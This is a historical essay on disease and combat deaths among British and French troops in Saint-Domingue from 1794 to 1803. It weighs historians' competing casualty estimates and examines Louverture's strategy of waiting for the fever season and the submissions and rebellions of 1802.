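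| Regiment | Background | Months | Deaths per 100 men in each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st Foot | Earlier service in Jamaica | June–August 1794 | 10, 8, 8 |
| 49th Foot | Earlier service in Jamaica | June–August 1794 | 6, 5, 10 |
| 23rd Foot | New from Europe | June–August 1794 | 22, 29, 10 |
| 41st Foot | New from Europe | June–August 1794 | 15, 24, 12 |
| 81st Foot | Arrived from Ireland in April 1795 | July–November 1795 | 7, 9, 25, 27, 17 |
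| 96th Foot | Arrived from Ireland in April 1795 | July–November 1795 | 24, 36, 42, 9, 7 |
| 66th Foot | Newly arrived | March–July 1796 | Under 1, 9, 17, 19, 6 |
| 67th Foot | Over a third recent recruits | June–August 1797 | 3, 3, 4 |

In the summer of 1794 the two new regiments lost nearly half their men in three months, about twice the share that the Jamaica regiments lost. The 22nd Foot had arrived with them but served mainly at Môle Saint-Nicolas, in the north-west. It escaped serious losses until September and then lost 60 per cent of its men in eight weeks. The following year was worse, and that autumn the 130th Foot lost 62 per cent of its men in one month. From May to September 1796 more than 600 British soldiers died every month, and a cavalry regiment, the York Hussars, lost 23 per cent of its men in ten days.

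In 1797 the deaths fell sharply. A quarter of the army was sick in May, but only 2.5 per cent died that month, mainly because the survivors had some immunity from earlier infections. But this does not explain why the 67th Foot lost few men, since many of them had been in the colony for less than nine months. Geggus partly credits a new commander, General Simcoe, who improved the hospitals, restricted rum and sent a newly arrived regiment to Jérémie. More troops were also moving into the mountains and the countryside, where they met less yellow fever and more malaria, which would explain why many men were sick but few died.

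When the British were leaving in July 1798, they had 2,100 men left, all acclimatized. The 82nd Foot had shrunk from 989 men to 31 in three years.

Geggus estimates that about 12,700 of the 20,200 soldiers sent to Saint-Domingue, or 63 per cent, died there, and that nearly 1,500 more went home as invalids. His total leaves out about 1,000 soldiers who died on the way, mostly of typhus in Ireland, and some 2,500 seamen. Other totals vary widely. Colonel Malenfant, a French officer, claimed in 1814 that Britain had lost 45,000 white soldiers, while a modern history of the army's medical service gives 7,500. The government told Parliament that 7,530 had died by the end of September 1796, but Geggus thinks the number was closer to 9,000. McNeill's figures of 15,000 dead out of 23,000 are higher than Geggus's but imply almost the same death rate.

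McNeill attributes all these deaths to yellow fever, but Geggus is more cautious. He finds that disease caused about 95 per cent of British deaths, or roughly 12,000. If every soldier had caught yellow fever and 20 per cent had died, it would have killed only about 4,000. For yellow fever to account for all 12,000, every soldier would have had to catch it and 60 per cent would have had to die.

Hospital records show that fever patients sometimes died at nearly that rate. At the Island Hospital in Jamaica, case fatality for "fever" was 17 per cent in 1791 and 14 per cent in 1792, but 53 per cent in 1793 and 59 per cent in 1794. The naval hospital at Môle Saint-Nicolas recorded 56 per cent in the last quarter of 1794, excluding intermittent fevers, which were probably malaria. Mild cases never reached a hospital, so the rate among all infected soldiers was presumably lower.

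Other diseases must have killed many of the rest. Geggus thinks malaria may have been as common as yellow fever among the British, though less deadly, partly because army doctors could treat it with cinchona bark, the source of quinine. Dysentery was common all year round at Port-au-Prince and Saint-Marc. At the Môle naval hospital, fevers other than intermittent ones caused only half the deaths, and dysentery and scurvy caused many of the others. Some men probably had several infections at once, which would help explain why so many yellow fever patients relapsed or recovered slowly. The general hospital at Port-au-Prince stood next to a marsh, so a man could go in with yellow fever and catch malaria there. Yellow fever very likely killed more men than any other disease, but nobody can say what share of the 12,000 deaths it caused.

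### Why peacetime garrisons had survived

Before the revolution, about 6.25 per cent of the French garrison of Saint-Domingue died each year, and by 1786 the rate had fallen to 2.86 per cent. One French regiment lost only 100 of its 1,200 men in seven years at Môle Saint-Nicolas. British regiments in the 1790s mostly lost between 50 and 75 per cent a year. The French regiments sent against the slave revolt in 1792 had died at broadly similar rates, so the British were not unusually unlucky or incompetent.

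The main difference was that thousands of non-immune men were crowded into the ports. Commanders made matters worse by choosing camps for military reasons, against their doctors' advice. In Jamaica about 2 per cent of soldiers in mountain camps died each year, compared with 8.6 per cent in lowland camps. The army doctor Robert Jackson asked his superiors to let the European garrison of Port-au-Prince camp in the hills around the town, but they refused. He warned that two-thirds of each new regiment would die every year if it stayed in the ports. The government tried to send regiments before the sickly season so that they would have time to adjust, but only four of about thirty landed between December and March.

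Men who fell ill also had a poor chance of recovering. The only useful treatment for yellow fever was good nursing, but at Port-au-Prince a ward might have 80 patients and one doctor, and the nurses were invalids or the worst soldiers in the regiment. The doctors made their patients worse by purging and blistering them, and Jackson often took more than 30 ounces of blood from men who were already anaemic. Hospital patients usually received a bottle of Madeira a day, although yellow fever kills mainly by destroying the liver or kidneys. Outside the hospitals, soldiers went for months without fresh meat or vegetables and spent their pay on raw cane rum, which many thought would protect them.

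The quality of the recruits, many of whom came from prisons and workhouses, is a weaker explanation, though people at the time also blamed it. The 82nd Foot looked healthy and had an easy voyage from Gibraltar, but suffered some of the worst losses.

### The totals for the Leclerc expedition

No historian has produced a comparable month-by-month count for the Leclerc expedition. The most detailed recent attempt, *El virus mortífero* (Murgueitio Manrique, 2025), draws on medical and administrative reports in the French overseas archives and cites the count in Girard's 2011 history of the war, *The Slaves Who Defeated Napoleon*.

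| Estimate | Period | Men sent | Dead | Causes given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geggus | Nine months of 1802 | 35,000 | Almost 25,000 | Not separated |
| Girard, cited by Murgueitio Manrique | 1802 | About 42,000 (implied) | At least 21,000 | Disease only |
| Murgueitio Manrique | February–November 1802 | 40,061 | 30,000 | 23,000 yellow fever, 7,000 combat |
| Murgueitio Manrique | 1802–03 | 56,061 | 51,000 | 30,000 yellow fever, 21,000 combat and wounds |
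| McNeill | Whole expedition | Over 60,000 | Over 51,000 | Upwards of 50,000 disease, about 1,000 combat |

Much of the variation comes from the periods the estimates cover. Geggus's figures stop around Leclerc's death, while McNeill and Murgueitio Manrique continue to the surrender and so include the reinforcements of 1803, which Murgueitio Manrique puts at 16,000. Some totals also include sailors, who made up 4,500 of the 28,500 men Murgueitio Manrique counts as landing by 17 February 1802. Men who went home sick or were captured by the British also reduced the army's strength without dying, so subtracting its last reported strength from the number landed overcounts the dead.

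The estimates are closer than they look once their different dates are taken into account. In 1802 the French lost 71 per cent of their men by Geggus's figures and 75 per cent by Murgueitio Manrique's. For the whole expedition, McNeill and Murgueitio Manrique both estimate about 51,000 deaths, but they disagree about the causes. McNeill attributes about 2 per cent of the deaths to combat, while Murgueitio Manrique attributes 41 per cent.

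McNeill's figure of 1,000 combat deaths must be too low. Murgueitio Manrique reports that the French lost 600 dead in the first assaults on the fort of Crête-à-Pierrot in March 1802 alone, and another 1,000 in the September fighting. Citing Leclerc's correspondence, he also reports 4,000 dead and 4,500 wounded in hospital two months after the landing, before the epidemic had properly begun. Some of the 4,000 probably died of other diseases, since Leclerc wrote on 9 April that fatigue and sickness were wearing out his troops, but an army with 4,500 wounded had clearly been in heavy fighting.

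This fits Geggus's remark that French battle casualties were "relatively severe", meaning compared with the British, who lost few men in combat throughout their occupation. Leclerc tried to conquer the whole colony in a few weeks, against regular troops in fortified positions. Geggus takes both the remark and his French total from an unpublished paper by the historian Bernard Foubert, so they are hard to check.

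Murgueitio Manrique's figure of 21,000 for combat and wounds is also doubtful, because he cites no source for it and it is almost exactly what remains when his 30,000 fever deaths and 5,000 survivors are subtracted from the 56,061 men sent. If he got it by subtraction, it includes everyone who died of dysentery or malaria, deserted, or went missing from the records. His estimate of 7,000 combat deaths by November 1802 is more believable, given the losses in March and September. If it is about right, combat caused nearly a quarter of French deaths in that year, compared with about a twentieth of British deaths in the 1790s.

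A historian could reasonably count some patients' deaths under either disease or combat. In October 1802 insurgents broke into Le Cap, burned what was left of the hospital and killed the patients. They also killed patients and medical staff on Tortuga, the island off the north coast where Leclerc was sending his sick.

### Checking the fever deaths of 1802

Murgueitio Manrique takes his estimate of 23,000 fever deaths in 1802 from Antoine Métral, an early French historian of the expedition, and not from the archives he used himself. *L'épidémie de fièvre jaune d'après les rapports médicaux (1804-1805)* (Adélaïde-Merlande, 2011) gives Métral's breakdown as 1,500 officers, 20,000 soldiers, 900 sailors and 700 doctors and surgeons. The round numbers suggest an estimate rather than a count. An inspector at Le Cap reported in August 1803 that 250 doctors, surgeons and pharmacists had landed with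 the expedition and that 119 of them had died or been killed. Métral's 700 is far too high for doctors and surgeons, though it might be right for all hospital staff.

Leclerc's letters and the medical reports offer a rough check:

| Period in 1802 | Reported deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March–20 April | 1,200 | Dr Peyre, the colony's inspector general of health |
| 21 April–20 May | 1,800 | Peyre |
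| 21 May–19 June | 2,000 | Peyre |
| Early July | 160 a day | Leclerc |
| August | About 2,950 | Northern hospitals outside Le Cap, plus Murgueitio Manrique's allowance of 1,000 for the rest of the island |
| September | 3,000 | Murgueitio Manrique |

If 160 men a day died from 20 June to the end of July, these figures add up to between 17,000 and 18,000 by the end of September. The real number was probably higher. The table has no figure for October, and the August figure seems to leave out much of Le Cap, where, according to Leclerc on 2 August, 100 men a day had been dying in the hospitals alone. But not all of these men died of yellow fever. Nicolas Pierre Gilbert, an army doctor who published a medical history of the expedition in 1803, dated the start of the epidemic to about 20 April, so most of the 1,200 deaths before then must have had other causes. Girard's figure of at least 21,000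 soldiers and sailors is consistent with this, and Métral's 23,000 is possible. A total of more than 50,000 deaths from disease over the whole war is much harder to support, since it would require more than 25,000 in 1803, when far fewer new men arrived.

Leclerc's returns of troop strength are hard to reconcile with other figures. On 8 May he reported 13,808 European soldiers on active service and 3,600 in hospital. By Murgueitio Manrique's count, about 27,600 soldiers had landed by then, which leaves some 10,000 unaccounted for. Reported deaths by that date total perhaps 6,000. Either fewer men had landed than Murgueitio Manrique estimates, or the return omitted some garrisons, or many deaths went unreported.

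The returns for individual regiments show the scale of the disaster. The 7th Line regiment had started with 1,395 men and was down to 83 fit and 107 in hospital. The 11th had 364 left out of 1,900, including the sick, and the 71st had 152 out of 1,000.

### What the French doctors saw

French doctors reported even higher case fatality than the British hospitals did. According to Adélaïde-Merlande, the expedition's health council wrote that fewer than one patient in five survived. Peyre wrote that losses at Le Cap rose from between 30 and 50 men a day to between 200 and 350 in May, and that only 50 men came out again. Murgueitio Manrique concludes from Peyre's report that 80 per cent died.

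The higher numbers are probably hospital admissions. At 200 deaths a day, Le Cap alone would have lost 6,000 men in a month, whereas Peyre gave about 2,000 for the whole army. Comparing admissions with discharges also exaggerates case fatality while an epidemic is growing, because many patients are still in hospital and some of them will recover. The health council also missed men whose illness was too mild to come to its attention.

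Saint-Domingue Lost's translated excerpt from Gilbert's *Histoire médicale de l'armée française, à Saint-Domingue* contains notes on four of his first patients. Leclerc's valet turned yellow after a week and began to recover on the fifteenth day. One of Leclerc's aides-de-camp died on the fifth day. An aide to General Hardy died during the fourth night, vomiting black matter but lucid to the end. The commander of Le Cap survived and convalesced on a plantation in the hills. Four patients are too few to establish a death rate, and these men had better care than ordinary soldiers, but the two recoveries show that the disease was not the near-certain death that some reports describe.

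Most soldiers were treated in terrible conditions. The army had left much of its medical equipment in European ports. Christophe's men had burned the hospital at Le Cap, and the sick lay on straw and crushed sugar cane in a large shed. At nearby Petite-Anse, the hospital occupied the ruins of a sugar warehouse beside a mangrove swamp and had no clean water. Mabit, a doctor who served in the colony, wrote that men with minor complaints came to the crowded hospitals and died there. Local doctors advised Leclerc in May to move his hospitals into the hills above Le Cap, but he did not do so in time.

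These doctors could not reliably distinguish yellow fever from other fevers. Mabit thought that at Les Cayes and Fort-Dauphin it had combined with "marsh fever", which was probably malaria. In *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, Garrison, Morton and Norman list an army surgeon's 1806 dissertation on yellow fever in Saint-Domingue, but write in their note that malaria wiped out the expedition. Yellow fever is much more likely to have been the main cause, because the descriptions include black vomit, jaundice and death within about five days, and because long-term residents survived.

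### The Haitian dead

Far less is known about insurgent deaths, because the insurgents left no series of returns like those of the British. Murgueitio Manrique reports that more than 1,200 insurgents died during the weeks of fighting around Crête-à-Pierrot in March 1802, about as many as the French had killed and wounded in the later stage of the siege. He takes the number from a French biography of Leclerc. Armies often overestimate the enemy's dead, and this figure covers one battle in a war of nearly two years.

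Any total for Haitian deaths is much less reliable than the French figures. Changes in the size of the colonial army don't show how many of its soldiers died. Louverture had 20,650 men before the landing and about 10,000 at the beginning of March, but many of the missing soldiers had deserted, accepted Leclerc's amnesty or joined his black auxiliary regiments. Thousands of men switched back in the autumn. Most of the guerrillas belonged to no regular unit, and the French also shot and drowned large numbers of civilians, whom nobody had reason to count accurately.

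Disease probably killed a smaller share of the Haitians than of the French, but the best numerical evidence is indirect. During the British occupation, about 33 per cent of the British army's European troops were regularly on the sick list, compared with 12 per cent of its locally raised corps.

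## Waiting for the fever season as a strategy

An army that cannot beat an invader in open battle can sometimes win by outlasting it. The defenders avoid any battle that could destroy them, leave the enemy neither food nor shelter, and hold out until hunger, weather or disease has ruined the invading army. In Saint-Domingue, the colonial army had to survive for about eleven weeks, from the landing of Leclerc's men at Le Cap around 5 February 1802 to the start of the yellow fever epidemic around 20 April. It is less clear that Louverture planned to win by delay. His generals fought hard in February and March, then made peace just as the French began to die in large numbers.

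### What Louverture knew about the fever

The best evidence that Louverture deliberately waited for the fever season is a letter he wrote to one of his generals in 1802, which McNeill translates. Louverture wrote that while "waiting for the rainy season which will rid us of our enemies", they had no resources except destruction and fire. He must have written it early in the invasion, since the rains were still to come. The letter survives because the French captured it. It shows what Louverture intended, but if the French intercepted it on the way, the general never read it and cannot have burned anything because of it.

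McNeill thinks Louverture understood that his soldiers, most of them born in Africa, would survive the fever season much better than Europeans, though he could not have known why. As a slave, Louverture had treated animals and worked in a hospital, and early in the uprising he signed his letters "Médecin Général", roughly surgeon general. McNeill presents this as an inference, and Louverture's medical experience is weak evidence for it.

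Louverture's war against the British is better evidence. In 1794 a British reinforcement from Martinique lost about 100 men at sea, left about 150 dangerously ill in Jamaica and arrived with only 300. Louverture took advantage of this to capture every British position on the right bank of the Artibonite. He fought the British until they left in 1798, by which time disease had killed more than half of the soldiers they had sent. In 1802 his army also included a battalion of 250 Europeans, the only men it still had from some twenty French battalions that had landed over the previous ten years. One of Leclerc's generals suspected that Louverture had put them in a single unit to show his own men what the climate did to European troops. The small size of the battalion made this clear, although some of the missing men had presumably gone home or deserted.

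His earlier campaigns, however, do not suggest that he liked to wait. He attacked the British at Saint-Marc twice in the autumn of 1794, and he later claimed to have fought more than 200 battles to push them back across the Artibonite. That number is surely exaggerated, but a commander whose method was to avoid fighting would be unlikely to boast of it. When British troops fell sick, he treated it as an opportunity to attack.

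Louverture had another plan for meeting a French invasion before he turned to delay. In 1801 he made an agreement with George Nugent, the governor of Jamaica, that would have given him more means to resist. Nugent cancelled it as soon as he heard that Britain and France had signed preliminary peace terms, which left Louverture to face the French without outside help.

### The French timetable

The French government also knew about the danger. Vincent told Napoleon that the climate would destroy the army even if Louverture failed to turn the black population against it. When Vincent added that the British might interfere, Napoleon replied irritably that London had objected to the fleet until he threatened to recognise Louverture as an independent ruler. According to von Grafenstein's summary, Napoleon then exiled Vincent to Elba because he feared such remarks would influence others.

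The story comes from Lacroix, who wrote after the defeat and thought events had proved Vincent right, so the wording may reflect hindsight. But after what had happened to the British, the warning didn't require unusual foresight.

Napoleon's three-month plan left little time before the sickly season. Leclerc was to publicly offer Louverture and his officers a choice between keeping their ranks under French command and becoming outlaws, but he had secret orders to leave no black officer above the rank of captain in the colony. The plan would have ended in early May, three months after the landing and about two weeks after the epidemic began. Even if it had succeeded on schedule, the army would have had to stay through the summer to hold the colony.

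The fleet also sailed late, because it had to wait for the peace with Britain and then lost another fifteen days in France. Lacroix and Lemonnier-Delafosse mostly blamed Pauline Bonaparte, Napoleon's sister and Leclerc's wife, for taking too long to assemble her wardrobe. This sounds like army gossip, and bad weather and poor planning probably mattered more. The squadrons had orders to meet in the Bay of Biscay, then at the Canary Islands, which lay too far south of the direct route, and finally off Samaná, where ships had to fight wind and current to hold their position. The minister of the navy had no say in these arrangements. Lacroix and Lemonnier-Delafosse both thought the fleet should have gathered at one of France's islands to the east and then descended on Saint-Domingue without warning.

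The fifteen-day delay mattered because Leclerc had so little time to spare. He had about 74 days between his landing and the start of the epidemic. If he had left on time, he would have had about 89, almost exactly the three months in the plan.

Leclerc lost more time off Le Cap. Napoleon's orders assigned the town to General Hardy's division of 4,500 men, but General Boudet's 3,000 arrived first and were ready to land. Leclerc wanted to send them in immediately. Admiral Villaret-Joyeuse, who commanded the fleet, refused to depart from Napoleon's plan, and the two quarrelled so badly that Leclerc nearly had him arrested. Boudet's ships were about to enter the harbour on 1 February when they received orders to continue to Port-au-Prince. Contrary winds then kept Hardy's division out.

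### Burning the coast

Christophe used the delay to prepare the destruction of Le Cap. He told the town's officials that the land would burn before the French fleet anchored in the harbour, but he let them ask Leclerc for 48 hours to consult Louverture. Leclerc would not wait. He wrote to Christophe that 15,000 men would land there at dawn and that another 12,000 were already going ashore elsewhere. The ships that had gathered at Samaná carried only about 10,500 soldiers. Christophe stocked the guardhouses with torches. On the night of 4 February his troops set fire to the arsenal, the barracks, the government stores and then the rest of the town. Lacroix put the damage at 100 million francs.

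Officers at Port-au-Prince made a similar threat. They warned that if the French landed without Louverture's orders, three alarm guns would signal the defenders to burn the colony and kill the whites, and men in the hills would relay the signal. The guns fired when Boudet's troops came ashore, and smoke rose in several places. The prearranged signal suggests that the defenders had planned at least some of the burning before the invasion.

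Historians cannot be sure how much of the plan was Louverture's. A French officer who went to negotiate with Christophe became convinced that Louverture was listening in the next room. But in the memoir he wrote as a prisoner in France, included in *Toussaint Louverture Archive*, Louverture claims he was in the Spanish part of the island at the time and learned about the fleet from a letter from Christophe that reached him on the road. He was writing to defend his conduct, so he had good reason to distance himself from the fire. The nineteenth-century Haitian historian Beaubrun Ardouin also held Christophe responsible, writing that he forced Louverture to resist.

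Louverture's part in the burning of Port-de-Paix is clearer. He ordered Maurepas to fight any ships that appeared and, if he was too weak to hold the town, to burn it and take his ammunition into the mountains. Maurepas set fire to the town on 12 February and the next day beat a French force that marched against him. Therrien writes in *To Shining Sea*, an online history, that Maurepas withdrew with his regiment intact. Von Grafenstein describes the wider policy as destroying the coastal towns so that the French would find no supplies, while civilians retreated to the interior.

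The burning made it hard for Leclerc to feed and house his army. Therrien reports that Dessalines left a trail of burnt plantations across the south and that Leclerc had to look for provisions on American ships in the harbours and in American warehouses. The soldiers at Le Cap had to live in the ruins, where they later fell sick.

But the burning was far from complete. At Port-au-Prince the French advanced too quickly for the garrison to burn the town. Laplume surrendered the south, and Paul Louverture and General Clervaux gave up the east. According to The Haitian Revolution, the French intercepted all the instructions Toussaint Louverture sent to his generals, and by mid-February nearly half of his army was fighting for Leclerc. They can't have intercepted all of them, since Maurepas did what Louverture wanted, but the claim about the army is plausible. Before the invasion Louverture had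 4,200 men in the east and 3,600 at Les Cayes in the south, together 38 per cent of his regular troops.

According to the same chronology, Louverture's only remaining option was to hold out until the rains. On this view, he waited for the fever because his other plans had failed. This fits the captured letter, in which he wrote that fire and destruction were the only resources he had left.

### Crête-à-Pierrot

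McNeill compares Louverture with other commanders who refused a decisive battle and let disease weaken their enemy. Nathanael Greene drew a British army around the Carolinas in 1781, and Simón Bolívar fought a Spanish army in Venezuela. Máximo Gómez, a leader of Cuba's war of independence in the 1890s, credited his success to "three invincible generals: June, July, and August". The comparison is only partly right, because Louverture's army fought two large battles within five weeks of Leclerc's advance inland.

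The first took place on 23 February at Ravine-à-Couleuvres, near Gonaïves. Louverture had about 2,900 men and Rochambeau about 3,000. The French won and claimed to have killed 800 of their opponents. Madiou put the dead at 300 on Louverture's side and 200 on the French side.

The second was the siege of Crête-à-Pierrot, a fort east of Saint-Marc that controlled the way from the Artibonite valley into the Cahos mountains. Dessalines held it with about 1,200 men. The French attacked in early March and failed. Boudet's division lost 480 men in another failed assault on 12 March, and the French lost about 300 more in an attempt on 22 March. Pétion, then serving with the French, placed guns on a hill above the fort. By the night of 24 March the garrison had little food or ammunition left, and the survivors escaped through the French lines. Rochambeau ordered his men to kill the wounded defenders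 left behind.

The numbers for this siege vary a great deal, and some of them are impossible:

| Figure | Usual estimates | Check |
|---|---|---|
| French besiegers | 2,000 to 15,000 | On 8 May Leclerc reported only 13,808 European soldiers fit for service in the whole colony |
| French killed and wounded | 1,500 to 2,000 | Murgueitio Manrique's 600 dead in the first assaults and roughly 1,200 casualties later make 1,800, before adding the first assaults' wounded |
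| Garrison | 1,200 | |
| Garrison losses | 500 to 600 killed or wounded, and 600 captured | The total is almost the whole garrison, which would leave hardly anyone to escape |

The highest estimate for the besiegers is therefore doubtful unless it includes troops recruited in the colony, while the lowest probably covers a single column. The figure for the garrison's losses may count wounded prisoners twice, or include men who joined the fort during the siege or fought outside it. The figures for French losses are more reliable, and they exceed the size of the entire garrison.

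Such a stand was compatible with a strategy of delay. Losing the fort did not destroy Dessalines's army, and the siege occupied the French for about three of the eleven weeks they had before the epidemic. It also damaged their confidence. Von Grafenstein quotes Lacroix, one of the commanders at the siege, who realised there how experienced the black soldiers were and that they no longer feared his army. His men could hear the garrison singing French patriotic songs, and he thought the French were beginning to wonder whether they were still the soldiers of the Republic.

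Still, it was a dangerous way to gain time. If the garrison had failed to break out, Louverture would have lost some of his best troops for a delay of three weeks. He could risk very few battles like it, since the French could send reinforcements by sea and he had already lost a large part of his army.

### Why Leclerc's men stayed near the ports

The obvious protection against yellow fever was to move the army into the hills before the summer. Greene's opponent, Lord Cornwallis, had faced a similar choice in South Carolina, where malaria made half of his army sick in the summer. McNeill explains that ships could supply Cornwallis's men near the coast, where they fell ill. They would have been healthier some 200 miles inland, but it was hard to get food and ammunition there.

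The mountains were much closer in Saint-Domingue, but Leclerc still depended on the sea for reinforcements, ammunition and much of his food. Many of the plantations that could have fed men inland had burned, and anything landed at the ports had to travel up roads that a few armed men could block. Napoleon's plan also required Leclerc to hold the ports, to control the colony's trade and to stop Louverture from getting weapons. If Leclerc had left only small garrisons there, he would have risked losing the towns through which he supplied the rest of his army.

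Leclerc could have tried moving men into the hills. The British had moved more of their men into the mountains in 1797 and lost fewer of them, and Leclerc's doctors advised him to put his hospitals in the hills. But hill camps needed guards and supply convoys, and he was short of soldiers before the epidemic began. The ceasefire in May might have made such a move easier. However, *Napoleon's Failed Campaign and the End of Louverture*, a teaching chronology from Mapping the Haitian Revolution, shows that insurgent revolts continued in mid-1802, so the interior was still not safe.

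Bolívar later tried to keep the Spanish in the unhealthy coastal lowlands of Venezuela and out of the cooler mountains. He wrote that the enemy would lose more men to sickness than he did, partly because of the places they occupied. Louverture's retreat to the hills had much the same effect on the French, whether or not he intended it. His order to burn the ports suggests that he was mainly trying to leave the French without supplies. If his main aim had been to keep them in the towns, he would have had some reason to leave the towns standing.

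### The submissions of spring 1802

The strategy ended just before it should have begun to work. Maurepas had already surrendered after his successes near Port-de-Paix, and Leclerc took him into the French army. Christophe submitted in the spring, and Louverture and Dessalines had also submitted by May. Leclerc let the generals keep their ranks, most of their troops joined the French, and Louverture retired to one of his plantations. By then, the French army's monthly deaths were rising, and the worst of the fever season was still ahead.

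In June the French general Jean-Baptiste Brunet invited Louverture to a meeting and arrested him when he arrived. Leclerc deported him to France, where he died ten months later in the cold, damp Fort de Joux without having had a trial.

One explanation for Louverture's submission is that the French had beaten him. They held the ports, had taken his strongest position in the Artibonite and had won over one general after another. When Christophe changed sides, Louverture lost the commander who had begun the resistance at Le Cap. But Leclerc had not destroyed Louverture's army, and the generous terms suggest that the French also badly needed the fighting to stop. Louverture had kept a force in the field through the eleven weeks before the epidemic, and he might have held out in the mountains for another month or two.

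Perhaps Louverture was biding his time. The captured letter shows that he expected the rainy season to destroy the French, and a ceasefire would let him wait for it without losing more men in another battle like Crête-à-Pierrot. His former soldiers would still have their weapons and officers. Leclerc did accuse him of plotting a new revolt, but this is weak evidence, because Leclerc had orders to deport him whether he was plotting or not. Those orders also make it hard to see the ceasefire as a clever trap for the French, since Louverture gave up the protection of his army and then went to meet Brunet, who arrested him.

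C. L. R. James attributed Louverture's submission to his loss of popular support. In von Grafenstein's summary of the argument, Louverture had lost the cultivators' backing because of how he treated them, and without them or his principal generals he had to negotiate. Madiou's description of the landings supports James. Madiou wrote that people who had fled from Le Cap came back cheering when French troops landed, and that many black and mixed-race inhabitants of Port-au-Prince thought the French had come to end Louverture's despotism, not to restore slavery. Madiou and Ardouin were both of mixed descent, and von Grafenstein thinks that Haiti's later conflicts over colour affected how they judged Louverture. But James, who admired Louverture, reached a similar conclusion about his popularity.

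The historian Carolyn Fick also thinks that Louverture had alienated the cultivators and was not in control of events. In her view, he saw the invasion as a threat to his own power and missed the threat to the freedom of half a million people. She finds this difficult to understand in someone who had been so shrewd before. Her view is also difficult to reconcile with his letters. He wrote to the commander at Jérémie that the whites of France and of the colony had united to take away "our liberty", and he warned other commanders that the French meant to restore slavery. He may have exaggerated to make them fight, but the danger had clearly occurred to him.

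James's explanation accounts best for the timing. A strategy of delay needs people who will hide and feed soldiers and put up with burned homes for months. Louverture was asking this of cultivators whom he had tied to their plantations, and of generals who could keep their rank if they changed sides. He probably gave up because too few of them would continue, although he may well have hoped that the summer would give him another chance. But the cultivators had not generally accepted French rule. Insurgents were still fighting in the hills in mid-1802, when Louverture was a prisoner and Dessalines and Christophe were serving Leclerc.

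## Why the population kept fighting and the black generals changed sides

After Louverture's arrest in June 1802, Leclerc faced no organised army, but he had too few soldiers of his own to hold Saint-Domingue. That month he had only about 10,000 European troops fit to fight, and the fever was killing more of them every day. By August he was also paying 12,000 colonial troops. So most of the men fit to fight for France there had probably served under Louverture a few months earlier.

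In late August Leclerc told Napoleon that he could not yet deport the black generals, because he was using them to put down revolts. Dubois thinks these generals were the main reason Leclerc's army lasted as long as it did. Early that month Dessalines attacked a rebel band under Macaya, an officer born in Kongo, and had some of the prisoners hanged and others shot. Dessalines hoped people there would remember the lesson for ten years. Leclerc called Dessalines the "butcher of the blacks" and gave him the most hated tasks. Leclerc was sure that the black generals hated one another and were too frightened to rebel, and he expected to destroy them one by one.

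### The rebels in the hills

Several officers refused to submit to the French when Louverture and his generals did. One of them, Sylla, held a camp at Mapou, near the plantation where Louverture had retired. His men dug pits and covered them with branches. They also hid nail-studded boards under leaves behind rocks or logs, so that attackers who jumped over would land on the nails. When the French attacked in late May, some of their colonial troops went over to Sylla and the assault failed. A later force drove him out, and he set up camp elsewhere.

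Sans-Souci, an African-born colonel, submitted in June but rebelled again in early July, when Leclerc ordered his arrest. He, Macaya and other leaders soon controlled much of the mountainous north. They ambushed French columns and burned plantations as they withdrew, and the French lost 400 men in one attack on Sans-Souci in September. In the south, insurgents with artillery besieged Jacmel. Whenever the French broke up a camp, its leaders opened another.

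Mobley's *A War Within the War* emphasises that many of these leaders had been born in Africa. So had most of Sans-Souci's followers, who were known as "Congos". Carolyn Fick's *The Making of Haiti* (1990), a history of the revolution "from below", gives these leaders and followers a much larger part than older accounts centred on the generals. The order of events supports her, because the bands fought all summer while the famous generals were serving France, and they prevented Leclerc from resting his army or doing without colonial troops.

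The rebels also had wide support. Lacroix reported that cultivators said their submission was only a truce until August, when they expected disease to destroy the French. In June Leclerc had boasted that without Louverture the blacks had "lost their compass". By late August he thought he needed to remove 2,000 leaders from the colony, including plantation managers who could bring their workers out in revolt.

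### Taking the muskets away

Leclerc began disarming the population in the west in June, with Dessalines in charge, and later extended the campaign to the south and north. (Bar Shuali and Murgueitio Manrique date its start to May.) The campaign brought in hundreds of muskets but also provoked risings at Port-de-Paix and on Tortuga, and some colonial soldiers in the north deserted.

The French were now confiscating the muskets that cultivators saw as the guarantee of their freedom, and ordering people back to work on the plantations. Girard argues that many cultivators naturally expected slavery to follow, although Leclerc repeatedly denied that it would.

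Leclerc tried to make the denial believable. In June a planter in Le Cap met one of his former slaves, by then an officer, tore off his epaulettes and told him to go back to the fields. Leclerc put the planter in the pillory with a sign calling him a partisan of slavery. When a French general asked for a supply of chains for the colony, Leclerc told him never to mention them there. He even asked Napoleon to stop French newspapers from printing jokes about black people.

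Some planters were using the whip again, against Leclerc's orders. He later admitted that French officials had sold a few black prisoners as slaves soon after the landing. These may have been isolated cases, but a cultivator deciding whether to give up his musket could not know that.

### The law of 20 May and the news from Guadeloupe

The law of 20 May 1802 kept slavery in colonies such as Martinique and Réunion, where it had never ended, and reopened the slave trade to them. For Saint-Domingue and Guadeloupe, it gave the government ten years to decide on a system. Historians often describe the law as restoring slavery, which Girard considers inaccurate.

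So nothing changed legally in Saint-Domingue. But in an attached explanation, which Dubois quotes, the government blamed emancipation for misery and death in the colonies and held that differences of colour and civilisation required great inequality. These arguments applied to Saint-Domingue as much as to Martinique, and anyone in Saint-Domingue who read them could reasonably conclude that the government was waiting for a better moment to restore slavery. Further decrees that summer barred black and mixed-race people from entering France without permission.

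Leclerc arrested Jean-Baptiste Belley in March 1802, even though Belley had supported the expedition, and deported him to France, where he died in prison three years later. Belley, who was born in Africa, was one of the three deputies who had brought the news of emancipation to Paris in 1794. Louis Dufay, the white deputy among the three, remained free. Dubois finds no political reason for Belley's arrest except that he was a black man who had held high office.

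The news from Guadeloupe did more damage. The French had defeated the rebels there, and General Antoine Richepance had orders to restore slavery but delayed because he feared another revolt. Some of the people he deported escaped from ships off Saint-Domingue and described what had happened. By August people were saying, prematurely, that slavery was already back in Guadeloupe, and even Leclerc believed it. Meanwhile, French slave-trading companies were writing to the colony to offer new captives from Africa.

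Leclerc complained to Napoleon that everyone now knew his plans. In late August he wrote to Decrès in a numerical code, asking him not to consider restoring slavery in Saint-Domingue for some time. Leclerc had promised freedom too often to restore slavery himself, but he would make it possible for his successor. Girard calls Leclerc a moderate republican, and Leclerc may well have preferred the cultivator system, but the coded letter shows that the rebels had judged the danger correctly.

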